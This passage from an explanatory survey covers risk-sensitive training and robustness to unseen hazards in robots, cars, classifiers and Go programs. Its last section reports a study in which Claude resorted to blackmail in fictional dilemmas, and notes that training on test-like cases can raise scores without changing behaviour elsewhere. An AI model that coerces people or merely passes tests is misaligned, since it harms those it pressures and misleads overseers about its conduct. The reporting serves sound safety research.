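Training for CVaR can also protect an agent when the nominal probabilities are wrong. CVaR at level α equals the lowest average return under any distribution that makes no set of episodes more than 1/α times as likely as it is nominally. For α = 1%, the limit is 100 times. Suppose the server agent moves to a company where every hour has a peak. These hours are about 72 times as common there as they are nominally, which is within the limit, so the agent's average return there can't be lower than its nominal CVaR.

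This protection doesn't extend to unmodelled hazards, because multiplying a probability of zero by 100 still gives zero. The server task varies only the peaks, apart from randomness that the sampler doesn't control, such as the exact arrival times of requests. Servers never crash, and a peak always has the same initial size. No third car appears in the driving game. The longer following distance might help the agent with an obstacle on the road, but these tests don't show whether it does.

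Greenberg and colleagues say one limitation of the method is that developers must control at least part of the training conditions "through a parametric family of distributions that needs to be selected".

### Training over many tasks

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to meta-learning, in which an agent learns to adapt quickly to new tasks. In its method, RoML (robust meta reinforcement learning), the sampler chooses the task, for example by setting the mass of a simulated animal that has to run. CVaR here is the average return over the worst fraction α of tasks.

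In ordinary CVaR training, a change in the agent alters the probability that an episode is among the worst, and common noise-reduction methods then bias the update. In RoML, the probability of a task doesn't depend on the agent, so this bias disappears. RoML can also train on every task it draws, and it uses importance weights only to refit the sampler, not to update the agent.

The 2023 experiments included 12 sets of running and walking tasks. RoML used one base learning method on all of them and another on six, which gave 18 comparisons. It improved the average over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18, with 30 training runs for each result. The size of the improvement varied widely, as these examples show:

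| Tasks (base method) | Worst 5%, base | Worst 5%, RoML | Average, base | Average, RoML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,072 | 1,259 | 1,558 | 1,581 |
| Cheetah, varying mass (PEARL) | 1,115 | 1,186 | 1,726 | 1,553 |
| Humanoid, varying mass (VariBAD) | 1,283 | 1,378 | 1,645 | 1,580 |
| Cheetah, ten varying properties, set a (PEARL) | 1,140 | 1,141 | 1,843 | 1,783 |

The last improvement is far smaller than the variation between runs. The average over all tasks rose in only five of the 18 comparisons.

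For most of these tasks, the family was narrower than it may look. After scaling a property x to lie between 0 and 1, the sampler drew it from a beta distribution with density proportional to

(x / (1 − x))^(2φ − 1).

This is a uniform distribution tilted exponentially in ln(x/(1 − x)). Its density always rises towards 1 when φ is above 0.5 and towards 0 when φ is below 0.5, so it can never concentrate in the middle or at both ends. If the lightest and heaviest bodies were equally difficult, the average x of the difficult tasks would be 0.5 and the fit would stay uniform, just as the single Gaussian's mean stayed at 0. With several properties, the sampler drew each independently, so it couldn't favour a combination such as a heavy body with a small head.

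The good results suggest that the difficult tasks in these experiments mostly lay near one end of each property's range. Heavy bodies were difficult, for example, and RoML's humanoid learned to lean forward so that gravity helped pull it along. Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of family reflects assumptions about the tasks, and that a family with one peak can concentrate on difficult tasks only around that peak. They add that the approach is hard to apply to tasks with no natural order, such as telling apart different sets of image categories.

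Even this restricted family worked better than a fixed list of difficult tasks. A comparison sampler remembered the five worst of its first 100 tasks and trained the agent only on those. On one set of tasks with ten varying properties, it averaged 1,340 over the worst 5%, compared with 1,697 for RoML and 1,536 for ordinary training. The five tasks were chosen while the agent was still untrained, and they apparently did little to predict what would be difficult later.

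### Choosing hard tasks with a learned predictor

Later methods drop the parametric family. *Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) trains a network to predict how difficult each task will be. The developer draws many candidates from the nominal distribution, keeps those with the worst predicted results, and trains the agent on them. Uesato and colleagues select candidates the same way in their search for failures, but they don't train the agent on them.

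Qu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Fast and Robust* that the method's performance on a walking task collapsed when it chose from eight times as many candidates as it needed. The selected tasks clustered in a narrow range, so the agent got too little practice on other tasks. Their method, PDTS, rewards batches whose tasks are far apart and can choose from 64 times as many candidates as it needs.

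A comparison of PDTS with RoML used two of RoML's own sets of tasks and the same base method for both methods. With varying body properties, the average over the worst 5% was 993 for PDTS, 855 for RoML and 847 for the base method alone. With varying mass, the figures were 1,296, 1,197 and 1,118, respectively.

A predictor can favour several separate groups of tasks, which a single beta distribution can't. But it can only select tasks that are among the candidates, so choosing one candidate in 64 can make a task at most 64 times as common as it is nominally. Qu and colleagues also point out that the method needs a numerical description of each task and assumes that similar tasks are similarly difficult. The hexadecimal codes violate this assumption.

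Qu and colleagues tested one set of agents outside the training range. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they trained agents on values of the randomised variable from 4 to 20, then tested them on values from 1 to 4 and from 20 to 23. The agent trained with PDTS lost the least performance. This is evidence that PDTS gives some protection beyond the training range, but the test covered only the variable that was randomised in training.

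Predictors also have to account for changes in the agent. Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, point out that earlier predictors learn from the agent's latest results and then choose tasks for an agent that has since changed. A single update can make the easier of two tasks the harder one. In their bound on the prediction error, the term for this delay is proportional to the learning rate, and collecting more results doesn't reduce it.

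Their predictor learns from past batches how difficulty changes from one step to the next. It gave the best average over the worst 10% of tasks in four of five control problems. In a walking problem, it scored −1.5, compared with −27.9 for the earlier predictor. They also used it to select arithmetic puzzles of medium difficulty for training a language model. Accuracy on a harder test set was 55.7%, compared with 51.1% when they chose puzzles at random. Because they selected medium puzzles, this result concerns efficient learning rather than protection against the worst cases. Both applications still drew candidates from the given set of tasks.

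*Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation* (2024) keeps an explicit proposal but uses a normalising flow instead of a simple family of distributions. The flow learns to generate harder tasks, with a penalty for moving away from the nominal ones. It can still change only the variables that describe the original tasks.

### Training without a hazard sampler

*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) trains on every episode without controlling the context, but replaces each episode's return R with min(R, C). If the cap C equals the α-quantile of the best CVaR policy's returns, maximising the average capped return also maximises CVaR. Returns above C earn no extra credit, so the agent gains nothing by risking a disaster to achieve one. The right cap isn't known in advance, so the method estimates it from the agent's returns during training.

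Mead and colleagues also criticise CeSoR's soft-risk schedule. Because training begins by optimising the average return, the agent may settle on a policy that is good on average and never leave it if the best policy for CVaR is very different.

The method in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) also learns from all episodes, by adding an objective based on the quantiles of the return. Luo and Delage describe CeSoR's sampler as requiring "partial or full control over environment stochasticity", which their method doesn't need.

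Without a sampler, the developer doesn't have to list the hazards or choose a family for them. An agent that trains on real equipment could learn from a fault that nobody thought to model. But each hazard appears only as often as the environment produces it. In the server task, such an agent would encounter a peak in about one of every 72 training hours.

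## Agents and models tested on a kind of hazard they were not trained on

The CeSoR tests did not show whether training on modelled hazards also protects an agent against other kinds. Researchers have trained simulated robots and cars, image classifiers, game-playing programs and language models on one kind of hazard and tested them on another, but only a few chose the training hazards with a method similar to exponential tilting or the cross-entropy method.

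### Protection, no gain and harm

Training on one hazard can improve an agent's handling of another, worsen it, or leave it unchanged. For example, a hypothetical agent drives at 20 metres per second and reacts after 0.7 seconds. Before any hazard training, it follows 15 metres behind the lead car and brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so it needs 64 metres to stop. A sampler then makes the lead car brake hard more often in training. The retrained agent keeps a gap of 40 metres and always brakes at 8 metres per second squared, so it can stop in 39 metres. The training included none of the following hazards.

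| New hazard | Original agent | Retrained agent | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lead car swerves around a box on the road | Sees the box at 15 metres and hits it | Sees the box at 40 metres and stops in time | Protection |
| A deer jumps out 10 metres ahead | Hits it at full speed | Hits it at full speed | No gain |
| A car is 20 metres behind when the agent stops at a red light | Leaves that car 70 metres to stop | Leaves that car 45 metres to stop | Harm |

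The agent avoids the box because a longer gap helps with both hazards. The deer appears within the 14 metres that the car covers before the agent reacts, so neither the gap nor the brakes help.

If the driver behind takes one second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, that car needs 53 metres to stop. It would have stopped behind the original agent, but it hits the retrained one. The sampler never put a car behind the agent, so hard braking was never penalised in training, and the agent stopped leaving a margin it used to leave.

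Researchers can't tell from a high crash rate on a new hazard whether hazard training didn't help or made the agent worse. To find out, they also have to test an agent without hazard training under the same conditions.

### Robots trained with forces and tested with other masses

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated robots against an adversary, a second agent that earns reward when the robot does badly. The adversary could push only at points the researchers had chosen, such as a walking robot's feet. In the tests, the researchers changed the robot's mass and the ground's friction, which had both been fixed during training.

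They expected this to work because an error in the model can act like an extra force. Suppose a force F accelerates a cart of mass m that carries an unexpected load Δm. Then (m + Δm)a = F, which can be rewritten as

ma = F − Δm·a.

The loaded cart moves exactly as the empty one would if somebody pushed back with a force of Δm·a. For a load of 2 kilograms and an acceleration of 3 metres per second squared, that force is 6 newtons. An adversary can therefore imitate the load if it can push with at least 6 newtons, even though mass is not one of its variables.

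Pinto and colleagues trained 50 agents for each task. For a hopping robot and a running one, agents trained with the adversary earned higher rewards under most combinations of mass and friction. But their average reward was also higher under the original conditions, so part of the improvement may reflect better learning in general. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023), which used many adversaries instead of one, also reported improvements for these two robots when mass and friction varied together.

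These adversaries are neural networks that choose each push from the current state. The method has no nominal distribution of forces to tilt, so it only loosely resembles a hazard sampler.

Lee and Lee (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Taming the Adversary*. They trained some agents on forces and others on masses, then tested all of them on both. The agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart, and each method had 20 training runs. Their method, CoDRA, rewards the adversary for the cost it causes relative to the square of the force it uses. In the table, a lower cost is better.

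| Hazard in training | Cost with no hazard | Cost under a strong constant force | Cost in the worst combination of masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 28.76 | 19.40 |
| Force from Pinto and colleagues' adversary | 0.59 | 28.48 | 21.85 |
| Force from CoDRA's adversary | 1.91 | 34.14 | 16.67 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.01 | 39.23 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.59 | 11.78 |

Lee and Lee drew the random forces from a normal distribution and the random masses from a log-uniform one. Both distributions are parametric, but Lee and Lee kept the parameters fixed, so these samplers are like a hazard proposal that is never refitted.

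Training on random masses helped with masses but nearly doubled the cost under the strong force. Training on random forces doubled the cost in the worst combination of masses. Both kinds of training therefore appear to have done harm on the hazard they left out. Pinto and colleagues' adversary made little difference to the worst mass result. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since even the gap between 28.48 and 34.14 was not statistically significant.

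Training on forces helped with new masses when there were two poles, one on top of the other, although it had appeared to do harm with one pole. CoDRA had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations of masses, and random forces came second in the same eight. Better learning in general may again explain part of this, because the agent without hazard training had about 30 times CoDRA's cost even when nothing had changed. In the ninth combination, a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, CoDRA's cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method that had disturbed the agent's own actions during training.

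### Cars trained on one source of danger and tested on another

Recent driving experiments come closer to tilted sampling. They take recorded traffic and replace one nearby car's path with a more dangerous one. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of generating such paths. The first follows fixed rules. The second, CAT, draws candidate paths from a model of driving and favours those likely to cause a collision. The third, SAGE, is the paper's own method, and it fine-tunes such a model to produce paths that are dangerous but still realistic.

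They trained agents on each source and tested them on all three. The last two columns describe driving under SAGE's hazards.

| Trained on | Collisions, rule-based hazards | Collisions, CAT hazards | Collisions, SAGE hazards | Route completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 46% | 45% | 44% | 62% | 8.77 |
| Rule-based hazards | 29% | 35% | 33% | 50% | 5.99 |
| CAT hazards | 39% | 30% | 37% | 58% | 6.85 |
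| SAGE hazards | 33% | 31% | 31% | 69% | 8.98 |

Training on any one of the three kinds of hazard reduced collisions on the other two, but the agent trained on a given kind did best on that kind. Training with CAT cut the collision rate on rule-based hazards by 7 percentage points, while training on the rule-based hazards themselves cut it by 17. Results varied by about 3 to 5 points between runs, so these figures give only a rough estimate of how much of the protection carried over.

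Slower driving plausibly helps against different kinds of hazard, because it gives an agent more time to react whatever path the other car takes. The agent that trained on rule-based hazards drove about a third slower than the one that had seen only recorded traffic, but it also completed less of its route. Speed can't fully explain the drop in collisions, because the agent that trained with SAGE had fewer collisions than the ordinary agent in all three tests and drove slightly faster in the one shown.

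*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) reports that training on scenarios with no possible solution severely reduces task completion and efficiency in normal traffic. Because the crashes in these scenarios are unavoidable, an agent can't learn to avoid them and may instead learn not to make progress.

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, a training method that uses exponential tilting directly. Let f(y) be the probability of path y under a model of ordinary traffic, and J(y) the agent's return when another car takes that path. ADV-0 aims for a distribution proportional to

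f(y) exp(−J(y)/τ).

ADV-0 draws candidate paths, estimates the return J(y) for each, and picks one with probability proportional to exp(−J(y)/τ). This is the usual tilting formula with the return in place of x and θ = −1/τ. With τ = 0.1, the best setting in the experiments, a path is about 20 times as likely to be picked as one whose estimated return is 0.3 higher.

ADV-0 also refits the path generator to the tilted distribution as the agent improves. The cross-entropy method would do this too, but ADV-0 minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence in the opposite direction. The cross-entropy method heavily penalises a generator that leaves out dangerous paths, whereas ADV-0 mainly penalises one that produces paths improbable under the tilted distribution. ADV-0's generator can therefore more easily concentrate on one kind of danger and miss another.

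The experiments used six learning algorithms with five runs each. The table gives the average crash rate for each combination of training and test traffic.

| Test traffic | Recorded traffic only | Heuristic hazards | CAT | ADV-0 without refitting | ADV-0 with refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 20.9% | 20.1% | 18.3% | 16.7% | 15.9% |
| Heuristic | 31.0% | 27.9% | 26.1% | 23.9% | 21.7% |
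| CAT | 36.8% | 31.1% | 31.3% | 29.9% | 27.1% |
| SAGE | 33.9% | 31.2% | 30.7% | 27.0% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 33.2% | 31.7% | 28.9% |

None of these agents had trained on SAGE's hazards, but all the hazard-trained agents crashed less often on them than the agent trained only on recorded traffic. With refitting, ADV-0 cut crashes by 22% on SAGE's hazards, 23% on its own and 24% in ordinary recorded traffic. These similar reductions suggest that the agent mostly learned to drive better around other cars, and little that was specific to ADV-0's hazards.

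The agents also drove through rare situations from real recordings, such as those with less than 0.4 seconds to a collision. When the surrounding traffic could react, the near-miss rate was 90% for the agent trained on recorded traffic and 63% for ADV-0. This is good evidence of protection against hazards that no generator had produced, although they were still mostly hazards of traffic and driving behaviour. Neither the training nor the tests included a burst tyre or the other variables missing from the cut-in tests.

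None of these robot and driving experiments isolates the effect of the proposal family on success or failure. Refitting ADV-0's generator, which changes its parameters but not its form, lowered the crash rate on SAGE's hazards by only 0.7 percentage points, less than the variation between runs. Without refitting, ADV-0's crash rate on those hazards was 3.7 points lower than CAT's. One important difference is that ADV-0 weights paths by the agent's whole return, while CAT weights them by the chance of a collision.

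To isolate the effect of the proposal family, researchers could train two otherwise identical agents on the same variables for the same number of episodes, one with a single Gaussian proposal and one with a mixture. They would then test both agents on a hazard that neither proposal could produce.

### Images with unfamiliar distortions

An older study of image classifiers comes closer to this design because it varied the form of the training hazard and kept most other things fixed. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 classifiers against eight kinds of attack, meaning deliberate changes to an image that cause a wrong answer. They searched directly for the most harmful changes, so they didn't use tilted sampling either.

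The most common training method limits how much any one pixel value may change. Kang and colleagues tested the resulting classifiers on six other attacks, including artificial fog, snow and warping. They scored accuracy relative to the best that training against each test attack could achieve, so a score of 100 means the classifier matched that best accuracy.

Training with a pixel limit of 4 raised the average score on the six unfamiliar attacks from 14.0 to 42.3. Raising the limit to 32 increased the score on the training attack from 72.1 to 88.1 but lowered the average on the unfamiliar attacks to 31.8. A developer who tested only the training attack would have thought the larger limit was better. The classifier trained with the larger limit still scored well above an ordinary classifier on the unfamiliar attacks, on average. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 83.9% at a limit of 4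 to 70.8% at 32.

Changing the form of the training attack helped more. When the limit applied to the overall size of the change instead of to each pixel separately, the score on unfamiliar attacks reached 50.7, and results improved substantially on all six attacks except fog. Training on both forms at once took twice as much computing and reached only 50.9.

Classifiers can also gain some protection without a search for dangerous images. One method mixed simple random alterations into the training images and raised the average score for the same kind of network from 13.2 to 23.2.

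*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) compared agents that play Atari video games. Those trained against tiny, worst-case changes to the pixels on the screen were more vulnerable than ordinary agents to several simpler changes that did not depend on the agent. The changes studied included different brightness and contrast, blurring and slight rotation.

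Earlier experiments suggest a possible reason. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, calculated the smallest changes that would mislead each agent. For agents with this kind of training, these changes were more concentrated in low spatial frequencies, or patterns that vary gradually across the screen. Resistance to fine pixel noise may therefore have come with greater sensitivity to broad changes such as a shift in brightness.

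### Go programs that meet a new attacker

In Go, the held-out hazard can come from an opponent that looks for remaining weaknesses. KataGo, which plays far better than any human, used to lose 97% of its games to an attacker that exploited its poor judgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. Its developer then started a small share of training games, initially 0.08%, from hand-written positions based on the attack. This resembles a mixture proposal with one small component for a known hazard.

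Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, confirmed that the original attacker no longer won any games against the improved KataGo. But after they retrained the attacker against this version, it won 92% of the time with a slight variation on its old strategy. Another attacker learned a different strategy, which gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly in a position where a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing. That attacker won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

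Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The final version usually beat all the attackers from earlier rounds. A newly trained attacker still won 81% of games at 512 positions per move. It was trained with less than 5% of the computing used to train KataGo, and it used another version of the ring attack. A human player would find the versions almost equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had not learned what they had in common.

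The training gave partial protection. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, the new attacker won 4% of games, whereas the original attacker had won 97% against the undefended program at that setting. However, the last attacker from the nine rounds won 42% of games even at 65,536 positions per move.

These win rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would fail under natural hazards, because Tseng and colleagues trained each new attacker to beat the defended program. A natural hazard, such as ice on a road, does not adapt to a car's training. The results are more relevant where people may deliberately look for a system's weaknesses.

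### A comparison with language models

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast for language models. Their test puts Anthropic's model Claude in a fictional dilemma where it can pursue its goal by unethical means, such as blackmail. They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22% to only 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

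This training on cases like those in the test did not improve results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues point out that it can make misalignment harder to detect, because test scores improve while behaviour elsewhere does not.

Training on a much smaller set of conversations worked better. In these, the assistant advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the assistant itself has no opportunity to misbehave. About 3 million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as about 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the resulting model also did better on the audit. Careful ethical reasoning may be the shared remedy, as a longer gap was for the braking car and the box.

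The form of the situations was one cause. Another was that Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this rewriting, the same kind of training left the misbehaviour rate at 19%.
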